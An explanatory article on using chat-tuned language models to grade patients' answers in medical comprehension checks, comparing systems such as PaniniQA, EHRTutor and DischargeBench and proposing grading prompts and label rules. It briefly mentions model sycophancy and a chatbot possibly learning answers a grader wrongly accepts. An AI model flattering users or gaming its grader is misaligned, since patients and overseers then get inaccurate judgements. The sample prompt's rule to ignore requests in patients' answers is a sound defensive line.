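# Using Chat Models to Grade Patients' Answers in Medical Comprehension Checks

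## What a medical comprehension check is

A medical comprehension check is a question that tests whether a patient has understood medical information, such as how much of a new medicine to take or which symptoms mean they should return to hospital. Doctors and nurses ask these questions aloud. In some newer patient-education systems, a language model asks them on a screen and judges the patient's typed answers.

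*PaniniQA* (Cai, Yao and colleagues, 2023) includes a short exchange of this kind, with a volunteer playing the patient. The discharge instructions (written guidance for patients going home from hospital) included the line "Please take HCTZ 25mg three times a day". HCTZ is hydrochlorothiazide, a medicine for high blood pressure. The system asked for the dosage of HCTZ, and the volunteer typed "25mg". The system replied that the answer was partially correct and that the dosage was 25mg three times a day.

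The label "partially correct" is the verdict, and what the system then tells the patient, here the full dosage, is the feedback. The discharge instructions are the source document, the text that the answer has to match. The model in its judging role is the grader. It is debatable whether this verdict was fair, because many people asked for a dosage would give only the number of milligrams. But a patient who knows only that number could take the medicine once a day instead of three times.

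### How much patients take away from a visit

These checks exist because patients forget or misremember much of what clinicians tell them. The *Guide to Improving Patient Safety in Primary Care Settings*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), cites one study in which patients immediately forgot up to 80 percent of the medical information from an office visit, and another in which nearly half of what patients retained was wrong. The 80 percent figure is the top of a range. *Patient-Reported Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a 2026 study, cites 40 to 80 percent for immediate forgetting. It also cites a meta-analysis by Hoek and colleagues, in which 47 percent of patients correctly recalled the discharge instructions that staff had given them aloud. The meta-analysis is probably the better guide because it pools several studies.

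Patients forget, and they also misread instructions. *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension*, also from 2026, cites an estimate that 50.8 percent of patients on many medicines misinterpret at least one dosage instruction.

Asking patients whether they have understood does not reliably show whether they have. In the emergency department study, only 4 to 8 percent of participants reported poor understanding, depending on the topic. Engel and colleagues, whom the same study cites, found gaps in what patients knew about their home care in 80 percent of cases. Some of this difference may be real, since the hospitals and patients differ, but some of it surely comes from having patients rate their own understanding. Staff often do not check comprehension at all. In the 2025 study *Unveiling the gaps*, observers saw staff assess it in 53 percent of emergency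 department discharges.

### Teach-back

The best-known way to check is teach-back, in which the clinician asks patients to explain in their own words what they were told, and explains it again if they cannot. AHRQ advises clinicians to avoid yes-or-no questions, because patients are likely to answer "yes" to "Do you understand?" whether they do or not. It suggests asking instead what the patient will tell their partner about the visit. If the answer reveals a misunderstanding, the clinician explains the point in a different way and asks again, until the patient can describe it correctly. AHRQ also advises checking a little at a time during the visit rather than all at the end.

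Asking the patient again after a correction is essential but easy to leave out. *Checking for comprehension* (2013), an article for pharmacists, divides teach-back into assessing comprehension, offering feedback and assessing comprehension again. A system that grades the answer, supplies the right one and moves on has done only the first two steps, so it has no evidence that the patient understood the correction.

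The most encouraging evidence that teach-back works concerns children's medicines. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) reviews nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants. It rates the evidence that these interventions make dosing more accurate as moderate in certainty, and the evidence that they improve knowledge of medicines as low. In one of the trials, by Yin and colleagues, 5.4 percent of caregivers who received the intervention made an error in dosing a daily liquid medicine, compared with 47.8 percent of those who received standard counselling. The trial counted a deviation of more than 20 percent from the prescribed dose as an error.

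That is a very large difference, but we can't attribute it to teach-back alone, because the caregivers in Yin's trial also got plain-language explanations, picture-based instructions, a demonstration of the dose and a standard measuring tool. Most of the nine trials tested similar packages. Chen and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of teach-back. They used visual aids to show 85 caregivers how much fluoride toothpaste to use, and added teach-back for about half of them. The teach-back group came slightly closer to the ideal amount, but the difference was not statistically significant.

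For adults, the reviews do not quite agree. Şenol and colleagues describe a 2026 meta-analysis by Vick and colleagues that found no consistent effect on knowledge, but did find gains in patients' confidence and adherence to health behaviours, on evidence of low to very low certainty. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) mapped 18 studies and found that knowledge was among the outcomes that improved most consistently, while results for hospital readmission were mixed. Only five of the studies were randomised trials, and the review summarised the direction of results without pooling them, so the meta-analysis deserves more weight on knowledge.

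Teach-back is a sensible practice supported by modest evidence. Nearly all of that evidence comes from conversations between people, often with a syringe or a picture at hand. None of it shows that asking a typed question and grading the answer automatically would have the same effect.

### Recall, comprehension and action

A medical comprehension check may measure whether a patient remembers an instruction, understands it, or manages to carry it out. It helps to know which, because a patient can remember an instruction without understanding it, or understand it but not manage to follow it.

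Recall is the ability to reproduce information, and how much patients recall depends on how they are asked. AARP's *Patients Can't Recall Half of What the Doctor Said* (2018) describes a Brown University study in which patients remembered about 49 percent of the decisions and recommendations from a visit without prompting, and another 36 percent with it. They remembered the remaining 15 percent or so wrongly or not at all. The same patient would therefore seem to recall much more when a question is full of hints than when it is open.

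Comprehension is the ability to explain the information and connect it to one's own situation. AHRQ says that teach-back does not test memory. Patients may look at their handouts while they answer, as long as they use their own words rather than reading the text aloud. By the same reasoning, a patient who repeats the clinician's phrases may not have understood them. A grader that compares a typed answer with a source document can miss this, because a copied sentence matches the document perfectly. Cai and colleagues turned fill-in-the-blank sentences into ordinary questions so that patients could not find the answer just by matching strings of words. That makes copying harder, but a patient with the instructions open on the same screen can still find "25mg three times a day" and type it in.

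Patients who can state an instruction correctly may still fail to carry it out. In a trial by Carroll and colleagues, which Şenol and colleagues include in their review, 93.4 percent of caregivers in the teach-back group correctly reported the dose of their child's new liquid medicine. When researchers observed the dosing at home, 30.4 percent of that group made an error. Even if everyone who misreported the dose also mismeasured it, roughly one caregiver in four knew the right dose and drew up a different one. Most of these errors must have been small, since the average error was 1 percent of the dose, but grading a typed answer could not have caught them. AHRQ recommends a separate "show-me" method to check whether patients can follow an instruction, in which they demonstrate with the actual pills or inhaler.

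### Whose performance the question tests

AHRQ reminds clinicians that they are checking how well they explained something, "not testing the patient". It therefore suggests that clinicians say they want to be sure they did their own job well, then ask the patient to explain the plan back to them. If the patient gets it wrong, the explanation has failed and the clinician should give a better one.

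A grader that returns "incorrect" reverses this by judging the patient's answer and showing the patient the verdict. Tone matters here because even teach-back with a human can grate. In *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients*, a 2025 interview study, one expert worried that clinicians who use it "sound condescending", as if demanding that patients repeat what they have just heard. A patient who feels examined may give the shortest safe answer or stop answering. A clinician who hears a wrong answer also learns something about the explanation and can change it for the next patient, but if the verdict goes only to the patient, the staff learn nothing.

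A system does not have to work this way. *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three labels to score the teacher. It is a screening test for language models that might one day explain discharge plans to patients. One model explains a plan, a second plays the patient, and a third marks the simulated patient's answers to six open questions as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The average is the explaining model's score. A hospital could likewise use the verdicts on real patients' answers to identify which instructions need rewriting, and could leave the word "incorrect" out of the feedback altogether.

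### Why developers use chat-tuned models

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. This training alone does not make it good at following requests, so developers train it further on examples of instructions with suitable responses, and on people's judgements about which of its responses are better. The result is a chat-tuned model, which can hold a helpful conversation. ChatGPT is a familiar example. Cai and colleagues tried two OpenAI models of the time as graders and chose the one behind ChatGPT, saying that it was optimised for chat and generally gave better responses.

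The first attraction of automating these checks is that it could save staff time. Jang and colleagues note that clinicians value discharge education but often lack the time to deliver it. Thakkar, Bhattu and Desai (2026), in *AI-Augmented Teach-Back in Dentistry*, make a similar case for dental clinics, where teach-back takes up time at the chair and there is no standard way to score patients' understanding. They propose automation, though their argument rests on indirect evidence from outside dentistry. AHRQ disputes that teach-back lengthens visits once it is routine. Its evidence is thin, since it comes from one trainee doctor whose data showed that her own visits got shorter, but the time saved by automation is also more often assumed than measured.

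The stronger reason to use a language model is that it can grade free-text answers. A simple program can mark a multiple-choice question, but multiple choice shows patients the right answer, so they can score well by recognizing it or guessing. A program that searches for keywords would miss a patient who writes "one of the water pills with every meal". A chat-tuned model can usually connect that sentence to the instruction, so the system can ask the open questions that teach-back calls for.

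A chat model can also respond immediately. Cai and colleagues wanted patients to hear right away that an answer was correct, or to get an explanation while the question was still fresh in their minds. The model can grade the answer and give feedback in a single reply, in ordinary language, at any hour.

A model that is good at conversation isn't necessarily good at grading, because the goals of helpful conversation and accurate grading can conflict. People like agreeable replies, and training a model on their preferences can encourage sycophancy, a tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy.

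### False passes and false rejections

A grader can make two kinds of error. It gives a false pass when it marks an answer "correct" that a qualified person would call wrong or seriously incomplete. It gives a false rejection when it marks an answer "incorrect" or "partially correct" that a qualified person would accept.

Another exchange from Cai and colleagues looks like a false pass, although they present it as an example of helpful feedback. The instructions listed guaifenesin, for the care of an airway stent, and a higher dose of nifedipine. The system asked which medicine treated the patient's low heart rate and high blood pressure, and the volunteer named both drugs. The system graded the answer "correct", then explained that guaifenesin was for the stent and nifedipine lowered blood pressure, so half of the answer was wrong. Readers would have to work this out from the feedback, and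 a tired reader might stop at "correct".

A false pass can lead to much the same problems at home as any other unnoticed misunderstanding. An expert in the 2025 interview study recalled asking a patient with diabetes, who was taking glipizide, to add a second medicine, metformin. The patient thought the new medicine replaced the old one, and the misunderstanding came out only three months later, when his blood sugar was still high. No grader was involved in this case. A false pass would perhaps be worse, since there would also be a record that the patient had understood, and the next nurse would have less reason to ask. Even an accurately graded check could have missed this misunderstanding. If a system had asked the man how often to take metformin, he could have answered "twice a day" and rightly been marked correct, even though he was no longer taking his glipizide.

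False rejections also appear in the PaniniQA conversations. According to one set of instructions, medicines had lowered the patient's blood pressure and the patient's breathing had improved. When asked for the result of the medication, the volunteer gave both facts, but the system graded the answer "partially correct". Cai and colleagues remark that replies like this may confuse patients. The error mattered little in that case, but it would matter more if the question were about a dose. A patient who had the right plan might conclude that something was missing from it and change it, by taking an extra tablet or by delaying the dose until they could reach the clinic by phone. A patient who knows that the answer was right may simply stop believing the system, even when it later catches a real mistake.

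## How a chat model is prompted to grade an answer

A prompt is the text that a chat-tuned model receives before it replies. Developers can create a grader without training a new model by writing a prompt that contains instructions, the medical text, the question and the patient's answer. The model's reply then contains the verdict. The wording of the prompt determines what counts as a right answer and whether hospital staff see the verdict.

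### PaniniQA's prompt

PaniniQA, the 2023 system behind the HCTZ exchange, grades answers with one short prompt. Cai and colleagues first told the model that it was a physician whose goal was to help the patient understand the discharge instructions before leaving hospital. They then supplied the discharge instructions, the conversation so far, and the current question with the patient's answer, each in a labelled field. Finally, they told the model to label the answer correct, partially correct or incorrect, and to write a reply that would help the patient understand the point.

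As described, the prompt did not define the three labels, so the model had no rule for whether to accept an answer that gave a dose but no frequency. The prompt also included no examples of graded answers, an approach called zero-shot prompting. The verdict appears only as a few words inside a message to the patient, so a hospital that wanted to count the wrong answers would have to search the messages.

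PaniniQA's design comes from dialogic reading, a way of reading storybooks with children. The adult asks the child a question, evaluates the answer, expands on it and gets the child to repeat the expanded answer. PaniniQA instructs the model to evaluate the patient's answer and expand on it, but omits the repetition, which teach-back also depends on.

PaniniQA wrote many of its questions from pairs of facts that a smaller model had found in the discharge instructions. For example, it paired ERCP, a procedure on the bile ducts, with cholangitis, the infection that the procedure was meant to treat. It then asked for the goal of the ERCP, so it already had cholangitis as a reference answer. But the paper does not list this answer among the grader's inputs, and the grader apparently had to work it out again from the full text. The stored answers would not always have been right. The smaller model's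 F1 score, which reflects both incorrect and missed findings, was only 49 percent for medical events and 78 percent for the links between them. Even so, a disagreement between the stored answer and the grader would have been a useful warning.

Cai and colleagues preferred gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, to text-davinci-003 because of its replies. They published no figures on how often either model graded answers correctly.

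### What the PaniniQA evaluation measured

Thirty people with bachelor's degrees and no medical education played the patients. Each worked through five sets of discharge instructions, one under each of five conditions. In one condition, they only read the instructions. In another, they answered a chatbot's questions, which a medical student had written, but got no feedback. In the other three, they got feedback, and the questions came from the medical student, from a GPT-3.5 model, or from GPT-3.5 combined with the fact-finding step. Cai and colleagues varied the order so that each condition came up equally often in each position. To protect privacy, they used synthetic instructions that physicians had reviewed.

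A medical student blanked out five to seven important medical events in each set of instructions, and participants filled in the blanks from memory after each round. With the human-written questions, participants filled in 92.7 percent of the blanks correctly with feedback and 80.6 percent without it, an improvement of less than one blank per person. Cai and colleagues call the improvement significant but report no statistical test.

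The quality of the questions mattered at least as much. Participants who got feedback on GPT-3.5's own questions scored 74.1 percent, which is worse than people who answered the human-written questions and got no feedback. Adding the fact-finding step raised the score to 88.3 percent. A likely reason, according to the physicians who looked at the questions, is that GPT-3.5 sometimes asked about things that patients didn't need to know or that the instructions didn't mention. For example, it asked how to maintain an airway stent, which the instructions didn't explain. The physicians thought this was still worth asking a patient, but it is a bad question for a grader because the source document contains nothing to compare the answer with.

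The gain from 80.6 to 92.7 percent is good evidence that feedback helped these participants remember the instructions. Because the feedback often contained the right answer, the gain is weak evidence that the grader was accurate. A chatbot that showed everyone the right answer, whatever they typed, might have done just as well, but none of the five conditions tested this.

More direct evidence comes from a medical student who read 192 of the chatbot's replies, from 30 conversations, and judged that 86.4 percent were correct and 74.1 percent had educational potential. So about 26 replies contained a mistake, and since a session has several questions, the share of sessions with at least one mistake was probably higher than 14 percent. Thirty people in three feedback conditions should have produced 90 conversations, and Cai and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at 30.

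The 86.4 percent is the share of replies that the student judged factually correct, not the share of verdicts that were right. A reply can be accurate about the medicines and still carry the wrong label, like the one about guaifenesin. Cai and colleagues also do not break the 26 mistakes down by label. The percentage would be the same whether they were all false rejections, which would mostly annoy patients, or all false passes, which would send patients home with misunderstandings.

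Only one person did this rating, so we don't know how often a second rater would have agreed. Cai and colleagues also had GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model of the time, score the feedback for correctness, and its average score was 4.14 out of 5. I put little weight on this average because we can't work out from it how many verdicts were wrong.

The participants also differed from the people who would use such a system. They had degrees, they were not ill, and the instructions were not about them. Real patients may well type vaguer answers, which are harder to grade.

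### EHRTutor: reasoning before the reply

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023) published *EHRTutor* two months after PaniniQA, with some of the same team members. They objected that PaniniQA gave patients the right answer as soon as they got one wrong. EHRTutor never tells patients its verdict on an answer. When the answer is wrong, it gives a hint and lets them try again.

EHRTutor uses several GPT-4 prompts. One extracts the key points of the discharge instructions. Another generates questions from expert-written templates that cover tests, medicines, complications and follow-up. A third removes any question that the instructions don't answer, which deals with the airway stent problem. EHRTutor then asks the patient the questions one at a time.

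In EHRTutor, Zhang and colleagues used a method called ReAct (reasoning and acting), in which a model writes down its reasoning, chooses an action, and notes the result before continuing. To grade a patient's reply, the model first writes a note about it in a scratchpad that the patient never sees. It rereads the scratchpad before each decision. If it concludes that the answer is wrong, it calls a separate prompt to write a hint. Otherwise it asks the next question. At the end, another prompt produces a summary for the patient and the doctor, including the points that the patient did not understand.

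This is closer to teach-back, because the patient gets a second attempt and the doctor learns what went wrong. But the tutor has only two actions, so a half-right answer has to either pass or fail. A false pass is also harder to notice than in PaniniQA, because the tutor moves on without an explanation that might reveal the mistake.

To test EHRTutor, Zhang and colleagues had a language model play the patient and randomly give a right answer, a wrong answer or an irrelevant phrase. Two medical students with hospital experience then rated the conversations. Each conversation started at 5 points on each measure and lost a point for every fault. EHRTutor scored 5 for the relevance and factual accuracy of its replies. Its lowest score was 4.36, for the rationality of its decisions, where the faults were misjudging an answer, repeating a question and ending the conversation too early. If the raters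 followed the scoring rule, EHRTutor made about two bad decisions in every three conversations.

GPT-4 and Claude 2 also rated the conversations. For rationality, they gave EHRTutor 4.11 and a plain GPT-4 tutor 2.86. The plain tutor's short prompt told it to play a doctor, ask questions and give a hint after a first wrong answer. The rating prompt named both systems, so the raters could tell which was which. EHRTutor also had templates, key points and a question filter that the plain tutor lacked, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning first.

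Because the simulated patient chose whether to answer correctly, Zhang and colleagues could have measured grading errors directly by counting how often the tutor gave a hint after a right answer or moved on after a wrong one. They report no such count. It would still have left out half-right answers, because the simulated patient was not set up to give them.

### From multiple choice back to free text

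In 2025 researchers from the same group tested understanding with multiple-choice questions, which need no grader. For *DischargeSim*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025) had experts write questions about 49 discharge notes, and simulated patients answered them after talking to a model that played the doctor. For *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025) trained a small chatbot that earned a higher reward when the simulated patient scored better on a multiple-choice test. A fixed answer key is attractive for this kind of training because, if a model had graded free-text answers instead, the chatbot might have learned to produce answers that the grader wrongly accepted.

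Free-text answers returned in 2026, in two different forms. The grader in DischargeBench, the test of models that explain discharge plans, works from reference answers. For each question, Jang and colleagues first have the model extract the reference answer from the discharge note, using only what the note explicitly states. If the note does not state the answer, the model returns "not applicable" and the question does not count. Otherwise, the model compares the simulated patient's answer with the reference answer and chooses one of the three labels.

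The other 2026 system, MedImageEdu, tests models that explain X-rays and other scans. *Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction* (Yao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) prints its prompts in full. The model first plans a few questions about what the radiology report means, and must be able to point to evidence for each. When the patient answers one, the model evaluates the answer in its next reply. It confirms a right answer and sums up the point in a sentence, or gently corrects a wrong or incomplete one. After answering a patient's question, it must ask the patient to explain the point back. This is probably the most natural conversation of the four, but the model doesn't record a verdict that anyone could check.

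| System | What the answer has to match | Verdict | What the patient sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaniniQA, Cai and colleagues | Discharge instructions | One of three labels | The label and an explanation |
| EHRTutor, Zhang and colleagues | Discharge instructions | A private decision | A hint or the next question |
| DischargeBench, Jang and colleagues | Reference answer from the discharge note | One of three labels | Nothing |
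| MedImageEdu, Yao and colleagues | Report, images and medical knowledge | No separate record | Praise or a correction |

Of these four, only DischargeBench has a published comparison of the model's labels with physicians' labels for the same answers. The weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.622 between the model and physicians and 0.815 between physicians. So the most carefully specified of these graders still performed clearly worse than a physician. Nobody has run the four prompts on the same set of answers, and the design choices below are supported more by argument than by experiment.

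### The main design choices

Giving the grader the whole source document is easy, but the model then has to find the relevant passage and judge the answer in one step. With a reference answer, the grader only has to judge, and a person can check the reference before any patient sees the question. This check is needed if a model writes the reference answer, because models make mistakes when they extract facts. When Jang and colleagues had a model extract discharge information from 320 notes for another part of DischargeBench, an audit found 183 items that the notes did not support.

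Prompts also differ on whether the grader may use general medical knowledge. Yao and colleagues allow it in MedImageEdu, while the DischargeBench instructions forbid it. Both choices can cause grading errors. Discharge notes are incomplete, and according to one DischargeBench prompt, the notes in its collection omit about 69 percent of the warning signs that good care requires. A grader limited to the note could then mark down a patient who sensibly lists fever as a reason to call the doctor, because the note doesn't mention it. Zhang and colleagues raised the same concern in EHRTutor. A grader that relies on general knowledge, however, may accept the usual dose of a medicine when the doctor has prescribed a different one.

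The best solution is probably to treat claims that the note contradicts differently from claims it does not address. DischargeBench already does this when it checks the explaining model's claims. For each claim, the grader decides whether the note supports it, contradicts it or does not address it, and then, separately, whether the claim is medically sound. The same two questions would work for a patient's answer.

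**Required elements.** A list of required elements shows the grader which parts of an answer matter, which a reference answer may leave unclear. For a new medicine, the DischargeBench checklist has separate items for whether the explaining model covered the dose, the route (by mouth or by injection, for example), the frequency and any side effects or precautions. However, the simulated patient is asked only for the name, dosage and route of each medicine, so a patient could answer fully without knowing how often to take anything.

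Lists also cause grading errors when they include items that don't apply to the patient. One checklist item covers procedures during the hospital stay, and the explaining model was marked down on it even when the patient had been treated only with medicines. The elements should therefore come from the individual patient's instructions. There should also be only a few, because having to name ten symptoms tests a patient's memory rather than comprehension.

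A few graded examples can show the model where the boundary between two grades lies more precisely than a definition can, but they do not guarantee good judgement. The DischargeBench prompt for checking medical claims includes five worked examples, yet physicians who reviewed a sample of the model's labels confirmed only 17 of the 35 claims it had labelled harmful.

**Reasoning first.** A language model writes its reply from left to right, and each word depends on the words before it. If the label comes first, as in PaniniQA's replies, the explanation cannot change it and may simply justify it. EHRTutor puts the explanation first, which is better in principle, although the order should matter less for the many current models that reason privately before they reply.

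Several of the DischargeBench prompts require JSON, a text format with named fields that a program can read. The checklist prompt, for instance, has a field for each yes-or-no answer and another for a supporting quotation. A program can then count the verdicts, and a nurse can check a quotation in seconds. Jang and colleagues also set the model's temperature, which controls how much its wording varies at random, to zero. This makes the verdicts more repeatable, though they can still be wrong.

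Once the verdict has its own field, the system can write the feedback in a second step. The grading step then doesn't have to produce encouragement, and the feedback can be kind without changing the recorded verdict. This takes a second request to the model and a slightly longer wait. The second prompt must include the verdict, or the feedback may contradict it.

### An improved prompt

A grading prompt that puts these choices together might read as follows. The wording is untested.

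> Compare a patient's answer with a list of required elements. The patient will not see what you write. If the source sentence does not answer the question, return "not applicable" and stop. Otherwise, for each required element, copy the patient's words that relate to it, or write "none". Explain in one sentence how those words compare with the element, then mark its status as "stated", "missing", "contradicted" or "unclear". For example, if the element is "for 5 days" and the patient writes "until the weekend", the status is "unclear" because the patient has not said when they will start. Accept everyday language and spelling mistakes, but do not assume the patient knows something they did not write. Ignore any requests in the patient's answer. Do not use general medical knowledge to choose a status. If the source sentence itself looks unusual or unsafe, describe the problem in a separate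 note for staff. Return JSON with the fields "elements" and "staff_note". For each element, give the patient's words, the comparison and the status, in that order.

Below this, the program would insert the question, the source sentence, the required elements and the patient's answer. An ordinary program, not the model, works out the overall verdict from the statuses, so the hospital can change its definition of "partially correct" without editing the prompt.

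Suppose the instructions include a line that Cai and colleagues use as an example, in which the patient starts "Toprol XL 25mg by mouth twice a day". Toprol XL is a slow-release medicine for high blood pressure and other heart conditions. The system asks how the patient will take it, and the required elements are the amount and the frequency. The patient types, "Just one a day, the 25 milligram pill, with my breakfast." A grader that followed the prompt would fill in the fields like this:

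| Required element | Patient's words | Comparison | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mg each time | "the 25 milligram pill" | Same amount | Stated |
| Twice a day | "Just one a day" | Once a day, not twice | Contradicted |

If the hospital's rule makes an answer incorrect when any element is contradicted, the verdict is "incorrect". Under the DischargeBench definition, an answer is partially correct if it captures some of the key information, so the same statuses could give "partially correct".

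In this case, the grader's note for staff matters more than its label. Toprol XL is normally taken once a day, so the instruction to take it twice a day may be deliberate or a mistake. PaniniQA's prompt gives the grader nowhere to note that doubt, and a grader that used general knowledge might pass the patient's answer without flagging the discrepancy. Here the grader records that the answer contradicts the instructions and flags the instructions as unusual. The system should then withhold feedback until a pharmacist or doctor has confirmed the dose, because the usual correction would tell the patient to take twice as much.

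If the prescription turns out to be right, a second prompt can have the model write feedback from the recorded statuses. The feedback might explain that 25 mg is the right amount but that the patient needs to take it twice a day, and end with a question about when they plan to take each pill. The model then grades the patient's new answer with the same grading prompt.

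## What "correct", "partially correct" and "incorrect" mean

The three labels have no agreed meaning, so the answer about Toprol XL could be "incorrect" or "partially correct", depending on the hospital's rule. *Long-Context Long-Form Question Answering for Legal Domain* (Kulkarni, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2026) labels an answer complete if it contains every necessary claim, partial if some are missing, and incorrect if a necessary claim is wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of how reliably language models recall facts, uses "partially correct" for answers that are accurate but not precise enough, such as "25" when the right figure is 24.8. If a patient whose dose is 2.5 mg says "about 3", that claim is wrong under the legal definition but arguably just imprecise under the AA-Omniscience definition.

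Before a grader can apply these labels, someone has to decide which elements the answer must contain and which document the grader should check them against.

### Choosing the required elements

"Dosage" can mean at least three things. When the volunteer answered PaniniQA's question about the dosage of HCTZ with "25mg", the system graded the answer as if the question covered both the amount and the frequency. Krause, Ziemann and colleagues (2023) scored the two separately in *What do older patients know about their medication?*, which was based on interviews with 100 hospital patients aged 70 or over. They gave up to two points for the dosage of each medicine and one for the frequency. "Furosemide 20 mg" earned full marks for dosage, so "25mg" would have too. *What do adult outpatients included in clinical trials know*, a French study from 2019, asked for the daily dose instead. The daily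 dose in this HCTZ prescription is 75 mg, so "25mg" would be wrong.

The choice of elements also determines which patients score well. Under the scoring by Krause and colleagues, a patient who says she takes "Xarelto, for blood thinning, one tablet in the morning" gets four points out of six. She loses one for not saying that the blood thinner prevents strokes and one for not giving the tablet's strength. A patient who knew the strength and the full purpose, but not how often to take Xarelto, would get five. Yet only the first patient would take the medicine properly. This scoring is acceptable in a study of what patients know, but a discharge check should require the frequency, and could accept "one tablet" if the patient has only one strength at home. Heck, Dubaschewski and colleagues (2025), in *What do patients with substance use disorders know about their medication?*, reused the scoring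 and noted that researchers have no agreed definition of medication knowledge.

The two studies also checked answers against different documents. Krause and colleagues used the medication chart from the patient's general practitioner (GP), or the hospital's chart if the patient had no GP. Heck and colleagues used the hospital's plan. According to earlier research that Krause and colleagues cite, GPs extensively change patients' medicines after a stay in a geriatric hospital, so the same answer could be correct under one document and incorrect under the other.

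### Missing and contradicted elements

Researchers in school science worked out much of this before chat models existed. Nielsen, Ward and Martin, in *Classification Errors in a Domain-Independent Assessment System*, split each reference answer into an average of about ten small facts. They found that a yes-or-no mark for each fact did not show whether the pupil had contradicted it or just failed to mention it, so they used separate labels for facts that the pupil understood, contradicted or did not address, and two more for less common cases. They also assumed that pupils already knew roughly a third of the facts, mostly because the question revealed them. Similarly, a patient who is asked how often to take Toprol XL should not have to repeat the name of the medicine.

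Dzikovska, Nielsen and Brew (2012), in *Towards Effective Tutorial Feedback for Explanation Questions*, turned these marks into one label per answer for SciEntsBank, a collection of answers from North American pupils in grades 3 to 6. They checked for contradictions first, so one contradicted fact made the whole answer "contradictory". Of the remaining answers, those with all the expected facts were "correct", those with some were "partially correct but incomplete", and those with none were "irrelevant". They then reread the irrelevant answers and relabelled any without scientific content, such as "I don't know", as "non-domain".

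The table applies these labels to answers about how to take Toprol XL when the instructions say 25 mg twice a day. The shares are for the 10,804 answers from pupils that *SemEval-2013 Task 7* (Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues, 2013) used in a public competition.

| SciEntsBank label | Share of pupils' answers | A patient's answer of this kind | Likely label in a three-label system |
|---|---|---|---|
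| Correct | 41% | "25 mg, morning and night" | Correct |
| Partially correct but incomplete | 24% | "25 mg" | Partially correct |
| Contradictory | 10% | "25 mg once a day" | Incorrect or partially correct |
| Irrelevant | 25% | "It's for my blood pressure" | Incorrect |
| Non-domain | Under 1% | "I don't know" | Incorrect |

With three labels, "incorrect" can cover patients who need different help. The patient who says "once a day" has a false belief and will probably act on it. The one who says what the medicine is for may have misread the question, and the one who doesn't know at least has a reason to look it up. Dzikovska and colleagues (2012) chose their five labels because tutors respond to them differently. A tutor can tell a pupil whose answer is incomplete that it is right so far and ask for the rest, but a pupil whose answer is contradictory has to change it. A pupil who says "I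 don't know" may be frustrated or confused.

For a three-label version of the 2013 competition, Dzikovska and colleagues kept "contradictory" and combined incomplete, irrelevant and non-domain answers as "incorrect". Nearly half of the answers labelled "incorrect" were incomplete but contradicted nothing. These incomplete answers would all have been partial under the legal definition.

Averaging can also hide the difference between contradictory and irrelevant answers. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had models rate coverage and contradiction separately, but GPT's overall averages were nearly the same for contradictory answers (1.48 out of 4) and irrelevant ones (1.55).

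### A rule for three labels

The following rule keeps the three labels but gives each a fixed meaning. It adapts the 2012 procedure to patients' answers, and nobody has tested it on them. The grader first gives each required element one of the sample prompt's four statuses (stated, missing, contradicted or unclear). A program then works through these steps in order and stops at the first that applies:

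1. If the source document cannot settle the question, give no verdict.
2. If the answer contradicts a required element, or adds a claim about the patient's care that the source document contradicts, the verdict is "incorrect".
3. If an element or an added claim is unclear, ask a follow-up question before giving a verdict.
4. If the answer states every required element, the verdict is "correct".
5. If the answer states at least one, the verdict is "partially correct".
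6. If it states none, the verdict is "incorrect", with a note of whether the patient answered a different question or did not know.

Step 2 is strict about answers that are part right and part wrong, and a hospital could reasonably label them "partially correct" instead. Dzikovska and colleagues had a separate category for them in one of their original data sets, but merged it into "contradictory" because such answers were rare. They may be more common among patients, who often have to give several facts about several medicines. But if the same label covers an incomplete answer ("25 mg") and a partly wrong one ("25 mg once a day"), it doesn't show whether the patient needs a reminder or a correction. The grading prompt in *Generative Language Models with Retrieval Augmented Generation for Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2024), which defines all five labels, avoids this problem by requiring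 an incomplete answer to be "correct to the extent it is written".

The sample prompt above has the model compare the answer only with the required elements, so the model would miss a false statement about anything else. The prompt needs another field for claims that aren't on the list.

Some questions have several acceptable answers, such as a request for one reason to call the doctor. Dzikovska and colleagues removed such questions from their data. A hospital can't really drop them, because they are useful to ask patients, but it can write the required element as "any one of the following".

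### The rule applied to published dialogues

Cai and colleagues printed four exchanges from PaniniQA, with their opinion of each reply in a heading. Zhang and colleagues printed two more as case studies. The last column of the table applies the rule above, which neither paper uses.

| Question and answer | System's verdict | Researchers' opinion | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosage of HCTZ: "25mg" | Partially correct | Helps patients review the instructions | Depends on whether frequency is required |
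| Medicine for low heart rate and high blood pressure: "guaifensin and nifedipine" | Correct | Has extra educational value | Incorrect |
| Whether to continue losartan: "no, changed to lasix" | Correct | Has little educational value | Ask a follow-up question |
| Result of the medicines: lower blood pressure and better breathing | Partially correct | Factually incorrect and confusing | Correct |
| Signs of another stroke: headache and weakness | None shown | The question asks for too much | Depends on how many signs are required |
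| Allergies: "I'm allergic to peanuts" | Incorrect | Nobody can verify the answer | No verdict |

The question that led to the answer "25mg" was flawed because it did not clearly ask for the frequency. Cai and colleagues do not object to the verdict. If the hospital wants both facts, the system should ask how much HCTZ the patient takes and how often, and "partially correct" would then be a fair grade for "25mg". If the hospital wants only the amount, "25mg" is correct, and the system should ask about frequency in the next question.

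The verdict on "guaifensin and nifedipine" is a false pass under the rule, because the instructions prescribed guaifenesin for the airway stent. Cai and colleagues do not comment on the label. The misspelling should not count against the volunteer, and Krause and colleagues likewise accepted "metorfmin" for metformin. The question also looks faulty. Nifedipine is not a treatment for a low heart rate, and the lines quoted in the paper do not mention one. According to those lines, the hospital stopped verapamil, which slows the heart, so stopping a medicine may have been the real treatment.

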